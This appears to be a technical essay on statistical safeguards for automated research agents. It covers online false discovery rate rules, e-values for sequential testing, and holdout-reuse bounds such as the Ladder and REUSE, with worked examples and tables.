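The Bonferroni correction does not fit this setting because it divides by the total number of tests, which is not known in advance. A related rule, alpha-spending, uses a fixed sequence of thresholds that add up to at most 0.05. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, give the example of halving the threshold at every test. This keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% regardless of how the p-values depend on one another, but the threshold falls to about 0.00005 by the tenth test, and later tests have almost no chance of finding anything.

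In *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013), Aharoni and Rosset note that research teams sharing a public database work independently and at different times, so any procedure that controls false discoveries across the database has to work without knowing how many hypotheses the teams will test.

### Alpha-investing and the marginal FDR

Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* (2008) replaced the fixed allowance with a budget that discoveries increase. The analyst starts with alpha-wealth W(0). To test a hypothesis at threshold α, the analyst stakes α/(1 − α), which cannot exceed the remaining wealth. The analyst loses the stake if the test finds nothing, but keeps it and gains a fixed reward, b₀, if the test produces a discovery.

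Suppose W(0) and b₀ are both 0.05. An agent stakes half its wealth, 0.025, which allows a threshold of 0.0244. The test does not reject the null hypothesis, so the wealth falls to 0.025. The agent again stakes half its wealth, which allows a threshold of 0.0123. The p-value is 0.004, so the test rejects and the agent earns b₀. Its wealth rises to 0.075, more than it had at the start, and the next test can use a more lenient threshold.

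The stake is α/(1 − α) because that amount exactly covers the expected number of false discoveries. If the null hypothesis is true, the test produces a false discovery with probability α. It finds nothing with probability 1 − α, so the expected loss from the stake is (1 − α) × α/(1 − α), which is also α. Over a whole run, the expected losses on true nulls therefore equal the expected number of false discoveries, E[V]. The analyst can lose no more than the initial wealth plus the rewards, so E[V] is at most W(0) + b₀ × E[R], where R is the number of discoveries. If W(0) and b₀ both equal a target level α, this gives

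E[V] / (E[R] + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the marginal false discovery rate (marginal FDR). Some later papers use E[max(R, 1)] as the denominator instead. Both versions divide one average by another, whereas the ordinary FDR, E[V / max(R, 1)], averages the ratio itself. Foster and Stine's abstract calls the marginal version the weaker criterion.

The FDR and the marginal FDR can differ greatly when some research campaigns produce many discoveries and others few. Suppose that nine campaigns in ten make 100 discoveries, all true, while the tenth makes a single discovery, which is false. The FDR is the average false share per campaign, which is 10%. The marginal FDR is only about 0.1%, because the nine successful campaigns contribute nearly all the discoveries in its denominator. A laboratory that runs one campaign and publishes its findings would care more about the FDR.

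Aharoni and Rosset generalized alpha-investing so that the alpha-wealth deducted for a test and the amount added after a rejection can vary, within limits that still control the marginal FDR.

### LORD and a worked trace

Javanmard and Montanari proved that a large class of these rules also controls the ordinary FDR when the p-values are independent. Their main example is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". In the version that Sargsyan uses for research agents, the threshold for test t is

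αₜ = γₜ W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋τ,

where the sum runs over the times τ of all earlier discoveries. Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the initial wealth, and γ₁, γ₂, … is a fixed decreasing sequence that adds up to 1. The first term spreads the initial wealth over all future tests. Each discovery then adds α − W₀ to the budget, and the rule spreads this over the tests that follow, with the largest part going to the next one.

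Sargsyan illustrates the rule with an agent trying to improve a program for classifying wines. The agent tests five changes, with α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005. Sargsyan chose the p-values to show how the thresholds move.

| Test | Change | p-value | LORD threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tune a curved decision boundary | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Rescale the inputs | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
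| 3 | Adjust the penalty on complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Use a polynomial boundary | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Drop some inputs | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The standard sequence begins with γ₁ = 0.0535 and γ₂ = 0.0116. The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027, and the first p-value is below it, so the first test is a discovery. For the second test, the initial wealth contributes 0.0116 × 0.005 and the discovery contributes 0.0535 × 0.045, for a total threshold of 0.00247. The second test, rescaling the inputs, has a p-value of 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but nearly twenty times LORD's threshold. The third threshold drops to 0.00057 because the first discovery is now two tests old. The second discovery raises the fourth threshold to 0.00290.

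The error bound follows from adding up the thresholds. The γ sequence adds up to 1, so the initial wealth contributes at most W₀ and each discovery at most α − W₀. The thresholds therefore add up to at most α × max(R, 1). The expected number of false discoveries is at most the expected sum of the thresholds used to test true nulls, so the marginal FDR is at most α. In the trace, the five thresholds add up to about 0.007, which is below the limit of 0.10 for two discoveries.

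With only five tests, LORD has no advantage over Bonferroni, whose threshold of 0.01 would be more lenient than any in the table and would pick out the same two changes. LORD becomes useful when nobody knows how long the run will be and discoveries keep coming. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, made LORD more powerful without weakening its guarantee. Their version, LORD++, adds the full α to the budget for every discovery after the first.

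### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD deducts from the error budget for every test as if its null hypothesis were true. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, reduce this waste by estimating how much of the budget goes to true nulls. Their rule deducts nothing for a test whose p-value is at most a cutoff λ, and deducts αₜ/(1 − λ) for any other test, where αₜ is the test's threshold. With the default λ of 0.5, a p-value of 0.2 uses none of the budget and a p-value of 0.7 uses twice the threshold. When the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform, the average deduction is exactly αₜ, the correct amount. Real effects tend to have small p-values, so they use little of the budget, and the saving can allow more lenient thresholds. The original alpha-investing rule is closely related to the special case in which the cutoff for each test equals its threshold.

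SAFFRON loses this advantage when many candidates are worse than the current version. A test of "no improvement" then tends to give p-values near 1, and SAFFRON counts nearly all of them against the error budget. *ADDIS* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) discards large p-values as if the tests had never happened. With its suggested settings, only p-values between 0.25 and 0.5 count against the budget, and the deduction for each is four times the test's threshold. If a change truly makes a system worse by one standard error, the average deduction is about 1.7 times the threshold under SAFFRON and about 0.45 times under ADDIS. An agent that edits a well-tuned program will often make it worse, so this difference could matter in practice. ADDIS needs a somewhat stronger condition on the nulls. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value P falls below any cutoff τ, then P/τ must itself be a valid p-value.

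### Power after a long run without discoveries

LORD's thresholds shrink quickly when there are no discoveries. With Sargsyan's settings, the threshold falls from 0.00027 at the first test to about 0.000002 at the hundredth and about 0.0000002 at the thousandth. At these thresholds, a one-sided test's power to detect a real effect of three standard errors is 32%, 5% and 2%, compared with 91% at a threshold of 0.05. A discovery raises the next threshold to at least 0.0024 and the power to about 57%, but a hundred tests later the power has fallen to about 13%.

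In the extreme case, which statisticians call alpha-death, the wealth is almost gone and only an effect with overwhelming evidence can restore it. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls this the biggest practical problem in anomaly detection, where a monitor may see thousands of normal readings before one fault. A research agent could have the same problem late in a search, after it has tried the obvious ideas.

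Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call the opposite problem piggybacking. An early string of discoveries builds up so much wealth that later thresholds become lenient. If good ideas then run out, a burst of false discoveries can follow, even though the FDR over the whole run stays within its limit. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent made most of its progress early, a pattern in which piggybacking could occur.

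For both problems, Ramdas and colleagues proposed a "decaying memory" version of the FDR, in which each discovery counts for less as it ages. With a decay factor of 0.99, a discovery made a hundred tests ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one. An analyst who runs out of wealth can stop testing until earlier discoveries carry little weight, then start again. This version suits a company that monitors a service indefinitely, but it works less well for a research campaign, because the final report usually presents all the discoveries together and the decaying version does not bound the proportion of them that are false.

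Refilling the budget also gives an agent an incentive to test hypotheses it already knows are correct. Suppose an agent reports 95 obvious facts and 5 new findings. If all 5 new findings are false, the share of false discoveries is still only 5%. Ramdas and colleagues let the analyst weight each hypothesis so that a false discovery about an important question counts for more. An agent could exploit weights it chose itself, so someone else would have to set them.

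### What the guarantees assume

The marginal FDR guarantees for alpha-investing, LORD and SAFFRON depend on two conditions besides the budget. If the null hypothesis at step t is true, its p-value must be valid given the past:

Pr(Pₜ ≤ u | past outcomes) ≤ u, for every u between 0 and 1.

The threshold αₜ must also be predictable, meaning that past outcomes determine it before anyone sees Pₜ. LORD uses the earlier decisions, and SAFFRON also uses which earlier p-values fell below the cutoff.

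Controlling the ordinary FDR requires stronger assumptions than controlling the marginal FDR. Javanmard and Montanari's theorem assumes that the p-values of true nulls are independent of one another and of all the other p-values, and that the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra discovery never lowers a later threshold. Without independence, false discoveries could be concentrated in campaigns that find little else, as in the example of the ten campaigns, and the FDR could be high while the marginal FDR stayed low. The original alpha-investing rule is not monotone, so the theorem does not cover it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, report that later work extended the FDR guarantee for LORD++ and SAFFRON to a form of positive dependence, but they consider even that condition rare in practice.

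Other rules work under any dependence among the p-values. LOND, a relative of LORD whose thresholds depend on the number of discoveries, does so if the analyst divides the threshold for test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 7.5 at the thousandth test. Each null p-value must still be valid by itself.

Sargsyan went through these assumptions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The result is the first machine-checked proof of an online FDR theorem, about 1,450 lines long. It isolates four conditions that a system has to meet:

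1. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is uniform, so it falls at or below any u with probability u.
2. Each threshold depends only on information available before the test.
3. Each null p-value is independent of the past information that determines its threshold.
4. The thresholds never spend more than the error budget allows.

Sargsyan's Lean proofs verify the marginal FDR bound for LORD with thresholds that depend on earlier rejections, which is how an agent would run it. They verify the ordinary FDR bound only for thresholds that do not depend on earlier rejections, so LORD's ordinary FDR guarantee still comes from Javanmard and Montanari's pen-and-paper proof. The Lean proofs also apply only at a number of tests fixed in advance, so they do not cover an agent that stops as soon as its results look good.

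Software can enforce the second and fourth conditions, which concern only the bookkeeping. The first depends on the statistical test, and a common test violates it. Cross-validation trains and scores a model on several overlapping splits of the data, but an ordinary t-test treats those scores as independent, so it produces too many small p-values. Sargsyan compares the two models' losses case by case on separate data and computes the p-value by randomly flipping the signs of the differences.

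The third condition is the hardest for a research agent to meet, because the agent writes each hypothesis after reading the earlier results. Sargsyan meets it by assigning each hypothesis a separate portion of the validation data before testing begins. With 10,000 records and 100 hypotheses, each test gets 100 records. If two models differ in correctness on a tenth of cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 3 percentage points, far too large to detect an improvement of half a point.

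### E-values and optional stopping

An agent may also want to stop collecting data as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary p-value does not allow this, because it assumes that the analyst fixed the sample size in advance. An analyst who recomputes a p-value after every new case will eventually see it fall below 0.05, even if there is no effect.

E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Under the null, the chance that it reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, so an e-value of 20 is enough for a discovery at the 0.05 level.

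A simple way to construct an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose an agent compares a new model with the current one on fresh cases and counts only the cases that exactly one model gets right. If the new model is no better, it wins each of these with probability at most one half. The agent starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 when the new model wins and by 0.5 when it loses. Under the null hypothesis the stake cannot grow on average, so it is a valid e-value at any moment. Eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6, and the agent can stop and declare a discovery. If the results are mixed, the agent can keep collecting cases without any penalty for having looked.

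*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, an agent system that uses e-values to combine several experiments on one hypothesis. Language-model agents work out what the hypothesis implies, design tests that could refute those implications and run them on data. The system converts each p-value into an e-value, multiplies the e-values and stops when the product reaches a threshold. One standard conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. Two such results multiply to 25, which passes the threshold of 20. Multiplication is valid only if each e-value is valid given the earlier ones, and this condition can fail when an agent designs its next test after seeing results from the same records. The method limits the chance of wrongly confirming a single hypothesis, so a stream of hypotheses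 needs a further rule.

### Online rules for e-values

In *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), Xu and Ramdas supplied such a rule, e-LOND. It sets

αₜ = α γₜ (Rₜ₋₁ + 1),

where Rₜ₋₁ is the number of discoveries so far, and it declares a discovery when the e-value is at least 1/αₜ. With α = 0.05 and γₜ = 0.001, the agent needs an e-value of 20,000 if it has made no discoveries and 2,000 if it has made nine.

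The rule controls the FDR under any dependence among the e-values. A false discovery at step t adds at most 1/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1) to the final proportion of false discoveries, because the final number of discoveries is at least Rₜ₋₁ + 1. A discovery also requires αₜEₜ ≥ 1, so it adds at most αₜEₜ/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1), which equals αγₜEₜ by the definition of αₜ. The number of earlier discoveries cancels, so the dependence among the e-values does not matter. Each true null has an expected e-value of at most 1, and the γ sequence sums to at most 1, so the FDR is at most α.

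This robustness reduces power, because e-LOND guards against dependence that may not exist. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed e-LORD and e-SAFFRON. At each step, e-LORD takes a fraction ωₜ of the remaining budget and multiplies it by Rₜ₋₁ + 1 to get the threshold. With a budget of 0.05 and ω fixed at 0.01, the first threshold is 0.0005, which requires an e-value of 2,000. If the first test succeeds, the second requires only about 1,010. Discoveries make later thresholds more lenient, but unlike in LORD, they never add to the budget. The fraction ωₜ can also vary, and by default e-LORD lowers it after a discovery and raises it after a failure. E-SAFFRON preserves more of the budget by deducting nothing for tests whose e-values are already fairly large. Both rules control the ordinary FDR, provided that each null e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the past decisions.

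Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, kept e-LOND's tolerance of any dependence and recovered some of the lost power. e-LOND wastes surplus evidence, because an e-value of a million counts no more than one that barely passes. Their closed version of e-LOND checks, for every set of hypotheses that might all be null, whether the proposed discoveries are consistent with the combined evidence against that set. Surplus evidence from one test can then make a later threshold more lenient. The closed version makes every discovery that e-LOND makes and sometimes more. Its computing time per decision can grow with the square of the number of tests, so the paper also gives a faster method that "donates" unused evidence from some hypotheses to others.

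They also bound a stricter quantity, the expected value of the highest share of false discoveries that the list reaches at any time. This bound covers an agent that chooses when to end its campaign. Later work showed that E-LOND also satisfies it.

In the comparison of methods below, "valid alone" means the p-value or e-value of each true null is valid without regard to the other tests, and "valid given the past" means it stays valid once the earlier outcomes are known.

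| Method | Evidence | Condition on true nulls | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-investing | p-values | Valid given the past | Marginal FDR |
| LORD, SAFFRON | p-values | Valid given the past | Marginal FDR |
| LORD, SAFFRON | p-values | Independent | FDR |
| Corrected LOND | p-values | Valid alone, any dependence | FDR |
| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | e-values | Valid given the past | FDR |
| e-LOND, closed e-LOND | e-values | Valid alone, any dependence | FDR, including at its highest point |

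### Evidence-Gated Research

Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, builds these tools into a procedure for agents that keep replacing their current system with a better one. A wrong replacement does more harm here than a wrong entry in a list, because the agent develops all its later candidates from it. The procedure works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a candidate, using anything it has learned so far, and then freezes it.
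2. The agent compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data. It does this in every environment that the laboratory declared in advance, such as ordinary test cases and deliberately noisy ones.
3. For each environment, a betting scheme turns the gains into an e-value against the null hypothesis that the true gain is no larger than a preset margin.
4. The smallest of these e-values becomes the candidate's overall e-value.
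5. The agent adopts the candidate if the overall e-value passes the e-LOND threshold.

Taking the minimum gives a valid e-value for the claim that the candidate is better everywhere. If that claim is false, the candidate fails in at least one environment. The e-value for that environment has an expected value of at most 1, and the minimum cannot exceed that e-value. This holds even if the environments are not independent. Suppose the ordinary cases give an e-value of 5,000 and the noisy ones give 300. The overall value is 300, which is enough if the e-LOND threshold is 200. However, one environment in which evidence builds up slowly can delay or prevent the acceptance of a good candidate.

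The e-values let the agent stop early and choose which environment to examine next, as long as it makes each choice before seeing the next result. In one of Guo's arrangements, the agent opens the second environment only after the candidate passes the first, which saves data on poor candidates. Dependent records, such as repeated measurements of the same patient, must be entered in a form that keeps each bet fair, for example as one combined observation.

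If the agent changes anything relevant about a candidate after seeing its evidence, including its prompt or settings, the changed version counts as a new candidate. It gets a new e-value, computed from new data, and takes the next place in the e-LOND sequence. Under these conditions, the agent can choose its next hypothesis based on the past in any way, because earlier adoptions cannot have influenced data that it had not yet collected.

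### Hypotheses chosen from the test data

Feldman's example of the students' diets shows why the requirement for fresh data is essential. If an agent submitted Feldman's three-food regression as its first formal test, LORD would accept the finding, because the p-value of 0.00009 is below the threshold of 0.00027 from Sargsyan's trace. LORD would have worked as designed, but the agent would have already made the error by using the students' data to choose the foods.

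If the agent had entered all fifty correlations as tests, the threshold would have fallen to about 0.000004 and the finding would have failed. But recording every test does not always prevent false discoveries. Suppose the analyst in Dwork and colleagues' pure-noise example enters all 101 tests in LORD, first the 100 attributes and then the score that combines them. The first 100 tests produce no discoveries, so the threshold for the last is about 0.000002. The combined score is eight standard errors from zero, with a p-value of around 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and passes easily.

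An e-value does no better. For data with a standard deviation of 1, exp(0.3S − 0.045n) is a valid e-value for the hypothesis that the mean is zero, where S is the sum of the scores over n records. On the analyst's 100 records, S is about 80 and the e-value is about 290 million, well above e-LOND's rejection threshold of about 49,000 with the same γ sequence. On 100 new records, the same formula would have an expected value of exactly 1.

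The e-LOND theorem does not cover this case. It allows any dependence between the e-values of different tests, but it requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If an analyst fixes two hypotheses in advance and tests both on the same records, an unlucky sample may produce two false discoveries at once, but each e-value still meets this requirement, so e-LOND controls the FDR. When the analyst chooses the second hypothesis because of a pattern in those records, its expected e-value can be far above 1, and the last step of the proof fails. Javanmard and Montanari name both data reuse and outcome-driven choice of hypotheses as sources of dependence, but their bound for dependent p-values also assumes that the p-values are uniform under the null hypothesis.

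Guo measured the effect in a simulation of candidates whose true gain in one environment was exactly at the margin, so that adopting any of them would be a mistake. When the procedure chose one of 64 variants using separate data and then froze it, the e-value reached 20 in 0.052% of 100,000 trials. When it chose the variant with the largest e-value on the decision data and used the same data for the decision, the rate was 3.802%, about 73 times as high. When it chose the same way but tested the winner on new data, the rate fell to 0.063%.

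The 3.8% is still below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, because the frozen test was very conservative. The experiment therefore shows how reuse inflates the error rate, but not how large the effect would be in a real project. The reuse was also mild because each variant had its own independent data, so a correction for 64 comparisons would have been enough.

Alpha-investing and its successors therefore bound the errors from repetition, but not those from adaptive dependence. A laboratory that tests every hypothesis on fresh data can rely on them fully. If an agent tests its hypotheses on a holdout it has already consulted, the "past" in the validity condition has to include everything it learned there. In the theorems for LORD, this past is only a list of earlier decisions, but an agent usually reads exact scores, error messages and plots, any of which could shape its next hypothesis.

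## Theorems that keep tests valid on reused data by limiting feedback

If an agent gets only a few short replies from a holdout, a statistician can correct for every hypothesis those replies might lead it to test. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, can come in 1,024 combinations, so they can lead the agent to at most 1,024 different hypotheses. With detailed feedback, nobody could list all the possible hypotheses. Limiting feedback lets a laboratory test a hypothesis on the same data that helped to produce it, which the online rules for p-values and e-values do not allow, but the agent learns very little about how its ideas performed.

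### Counting the hypotheses that could have arisen

Suppose an agent has received b bits of feedback that depend on the holdout. Everything else that shapes its next hypothesis, including its training data and random seed, is independent of the holdout and can be treated as fixed. The next hypothesis then depends only on the b bits, so at most 2^b hypotheses are possible. Testing any one of them at threshold γ gives a false positive with probability at most γ, so the chance that at least one of the 2^b tests would give a false positive is at most 2^b × γ. A threshold of α/2^b therefore keeps the error rate at or below α, whichever hypothesis the agent tests. Dwork and colleagues proved this description-length bound in their work on holdout reuse.

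With ten bits and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.00005, and an effect must reach 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. With a hundred bits, it must reach 11.7. The required effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits, so the first few bits raise it the most. The corrections for Feldman's 19,600 possible regressions and for the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign signs in the pure-noise example applied this same bound, with about 14 bits and 100 bits respectively.

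The description-length bound, unlike the theorems on noisy answers, applies to any test, including one that reports a p-value. It requires no added noise, and the records need not be independent as long as each test would be valid if chosen in advance.

The same count gives margins of error for scores. Gallego uses Lean to work out a version that covers loops that keep the better of two programs. After ten rounds with one bit of feedback each, about 530 test cases are enough to certify a score to within a tenth of its range. If the loop instead returns full-precision measurements for three configurations in every round, the feedback totals 1,920 bits and about 67,000 cases are needed.

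### Max-information and corrected p-values

Counting bits works badly for noisy answers. A noisy score can take a huge number of values, yet it may reveal almost nothing about any record. Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to cover both kinds of feedback. If X is the dataset and Z is what the agent has seen, their max-information is the smallest k for which

Pr[X = x | Z = z] ≤ 2^k · Pr[X = x]

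for every possible x and z. In other words, no feedback can make any particular dataset more than 2^k times as probable as it was before. An approximate version allows this limit to fail with a small probability β.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, turned this measure into a correction for p-values. If the agent's choice of test has β-approximate max-information of at most k bits, the corrected threshold is

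γ = (α − β) / 2^k.

The proof starts with an agent that chooses its test without seeing the data, for which the probability of a false discovery is at most γ. Dependence on the data can multiply the probability of any event by at most 2^k and add at most β, so the probability of a false discovery is at most 2^k × γ + β, which equals α. With ten bits, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the threshold γ is 0.04/1,024, or about 0.00004.

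The definition limits the worst case because a limit on the average would still let an agent usually learn nothing and occasionally learn a great deal. Dwork and colleagues show that if feedback reveals one bit on average, an error that should happen once in a million trials could happen in as many as 2.5% of them. With a max-information of one bit, the error's probability can at most double.

Differentially private feedback has low max-information, so noisy answers can also support valid p-values. Suppose the holdout has 10,000 records, β is 0.01 and the whole exchange with the agent is differentially private with δ = 0. If ε is 0.01, the max-information is about 3 bits and the corrected p-value threshold is about 0.005. If ε is 0.05, the max-information is about 30 bits and the threshold falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. A hypothesis test can therefore require extremely strong evidence even at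 a privacy level that keeps averages accurate to within a few points.

Rogers and colleagues extended the result to differential privacy with a positive δ. This matters for long runs because ε needs to grow only with the square root of the number of analyses, so a laboratory can run roughly the square of the previous number of tests with the same correction. Short messages and feedback with δ = 0 can come in any order, and their bits add up, but feedback with a positive δ has to come first. In a counterexample, a short message followed by feedback with a positive δ reveals the entire dataset, even though each step looks safe by itself.

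### The Ladder

Competition organizers faced this problem before research agents did. Participants submit models, see their scores on a public leaderboard and adjust their next submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that posts a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. It works with losses, such as the share of wrong answers, so lower is better:

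1. Choose a step size η and set the posted loss to infinity.
2. When a model arrives, compute its loss on the holdout.
3. If this is below the posted loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and post it.
4. Otherwise, return the old posted loss again.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the posted loss is 18%. Models with losses of 17.4% and 40% both get the reply "18%", while a model with a loss of 16.7% gets "17%". The participant therefore learns nothing from small differences, which they would need to build a majority vote from many models that scored slightly better by chance.

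The proof counts the possible transcripts. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with a step size of η, the posted loss can fall only about 1/η times. The whole exchange can be reconstructed from a list of when each fall happened and the new value, which takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits after t submissions. Smaller steps give finer scores but allow more possible transcripts, which weakens the error guarantee. With 10,000 records and 1,000 submissions, a step of one point allows up to about 1,900 bits, and the guaranteed error is about 27 points, including rounding. A step of five points reduces these to about 360 bits and 16 points.

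With the best step size, the Ladder's error after k submissions is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With constants set to 1, this is 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 records, compared with 0.32 for exact scores and 0.056 for noisy ones. The Ladder's error barely grows with the number of submissions, so it falls below the error of noisy scores at roughly 20,000 submissions. The hardness theorems, which limit efficient mechanisms to about n² questions, do not apply because the Ladder guarantees an accurate value only for the best model so far. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can have an error below order √(log k / n), even if participants choose all their models in advance. They left open whether the gap between this bound and the Ladder's rate can be closed.

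These are worst-case figures, and the posted loss usually falls far fewer than 1/η times. If an attacker submits random guesses, each new best score makes another less likely, so only about log k of the k submissions set a record. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that needs no step size and posts a new score when the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. They call this test a heuristic because it uses a lenient significance threshold of about 0.15 and does not correct for adaptive choices.

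### One bit for each query

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further. Their version of the Ladder reports only whether the agent's latest model beat the best so far, without revealing a score. Before the run starts, the laboratory sets limits on the number of queries, T, and the number of improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

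If 50 queries each return yes or no, and the first always returns yes, there are 2⁴⁹ possible transcripts, or about 560 trillion. The bound does not need to cover all of them equally. When most answers are no, the positions of the few yeses determine the whole transcript. With seven improvements, the first yes is fixed and the other six can fall at any of the 49 later queries, which gives 49-choose-6 possibilities, or about 14 million, and takes about 24 bits to encode instead of 49.

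In general, at most N = (T − 1 choose j − 1) different models could be the j-th best-so-far model. With n validation records, its validation score is within

√( ln(2N/δⱼ) / 2n )

of its population value, where δⱼ is the share of the error budget for that improvement. With 50 queries, 5,000 records, at most seven improvements and an even split of a 5% error budget, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. All seven margins hold at once with 95% confidence. Counting every possible transcript would give a margin of 6.1 points throughout.

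The saving increases with the length of the run. If an agent makes 1,000 queries and finds seven improvements, recording the positions of those improvements takes about 50 bits, and the last margin is 6.4 points. Counting all the answers would take 999 bits and give a margin of 26 points. An agent can therefore fail many times without widening the margins much, but each success makes later conclusions less certain. For classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues also use a sharper inequality that cuts the margins by up to half when accuracy is far from 50%.

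The idea of correcting mainly for rare answers comes from SparseValidate, an algorithm that Dwork and colleagues published alongside Thresholdout. The analyst can ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a p-value falls below some threshold, up to a limit of m questions and B yeses. The correction factor is then at most m^B, so the analyst should phrase questions to make "no" the usual answer.

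A laboratory can also restrict what information leaves the search. In another design by Bertran and colleagues, one agent explores with full validation scores, then passes a short message to a fresh agent, which builds a model from only the message and the training data. The number of possible short messages is limited, so the same bound covers the second agent's model. However, the bound is loose because the count includes every string of tokens, most of them gibberish. For a 32-token message, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 records, the margin is about 19 points.

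The one-bit ladder does not test whether each new best model is truly better than the last. It returns a yes even for a gain of a single record, which may well be due to chance. The margins certify progress only when the intervals of two models do not overlap. The ladder's count does cover the information that promotion decisions reveal, so Sun and colleagues are unfair to include it among the earlier methods they criticize for ignoring that information.

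### REUSE: a test for every promotion

Sun and colleagues provide that test in a procedure called REUSE. In each round, an agent proposes K candidates to replace the current system. REUSE compares each with the current system on a fixed evaluation set of n tasks and tells the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the entire run is a real improvement on the population. REUSE therefore controls the family-wise error rate, which is stricter than the FDR control of the online rules.

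The comparison is a paired sign test, which, like the betting e-value, uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two systems gets right. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many heads as the candidate has wins when a fair coin is tossed once for each such task. If 1,000 of 10,000 tasks are of this kind and the candidate wins 560 of them, its measured gain is 1.2 percentage points and its p-value is about 0.00008.

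This p-value is valid for a candidate chosen without the evaluation set, but the agent chose its candidate after seeing earlier decisions on that set. REUSE deals with this by imagining every sequence of decisions that the agent might have seen. Before round t, p promotions can have happened in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each can have selected any of K candidates. The number of possible histories is

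(t − 1 choose p) × K^p.

For any one of these histories, fixed in advance, the agent's model, random seed and development data determine which candidates it would propose next. The evaluation set plays no part in that choice, so the sign test is valid for each of those candidates. The actual run follows one of the histories, so if none of the tests across all the histories would give a false promotion, the run cannot contain one.

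REUSE divides the error budget among all these tests. Each candidate in round t, after p promotions, gets

δ = α × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ [ (t − 1 choose p) × K^(p+1) ].

The first fraction divides α among the rounds, and the second divides each round's share according to the number of earlier promotions. Each infinite series of fractions sums to 1. The denominator is the number of histories times K, the number of candidates in the current round. Summing δ over all candidates and histories cancels the denominator, and summing over the possible numbers of promotions and the rounds then gives at most α. By the union bound, the probability of any failure is therefore at most α.

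For α = 0.05 and K = 8, each candidate in the first round gets 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 8, or about 0.0016. By round 50, after three promotions, there are 9.4 million possible histories and each candidate gets about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. REUSE uses half of δ for the sign test and half for a lower confidence bound on the size of the gain. The sum of these bounds over all promotions is a certified minimum for the run's total progress.

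The candidate that won 560 of 1,000 tasks would pass in round 1, where its p-value must be below 0.0008. In round 50, after three promotions, it would need to win more than 620. Sun and colleagues give the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect as approximately

√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n ),

where d is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree. The table uses d = 10%, α = 0.05 and K = 8.

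| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Budget per candidate | Smallest gain, 10,000 tasks | Smallest gain, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0016 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 3 | 9.4 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 6 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3.4 points | 7.6 points |

The budget shrinks by a factor of about 10²² from the first row to the last, but the smallest detectable gain less than triples. Reuse also compares well with fresh data. If a laboratory split the 10,000 tasks across 50 rounds of 200 tasks each, the smallest detectable gain would be about 9.5 points after a Bonferroni correction for 400 comparisons.

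The limits are still too high for many research agents. To detect a gain of half a point, REUSE would need about 57,000 tasks in round 1 and about 260,000 in round 50 after three promotions. Edits that change few answers are easier to judge. When two systems disagree on only 1% of tasks, the limit in round 50 with 10,000 tasks falls from 2.6 points to 0.8. The agent can also use development data to choose the best of its eight candidates before REUSE tests it, which reduces K to 1 and the limit from 2.6 points to 2.2.

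### Why an uneven budget can beat an even one

The most obvious alternative is to give every possible comparison an equal share of α. A run of 50 rounds with eight candidates each has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible comparisons across all histories, so with equal shares the smallest detectable gain on 10,000 tasks would be 4.8 points in every round. Nearly all of those histories contain dozens of promotions, which a real run is unlikely to produce. REUSE gives more of α to early rounds and to histories with few promotions, so the smallest gain it can detect in the first round is 1.2 points.

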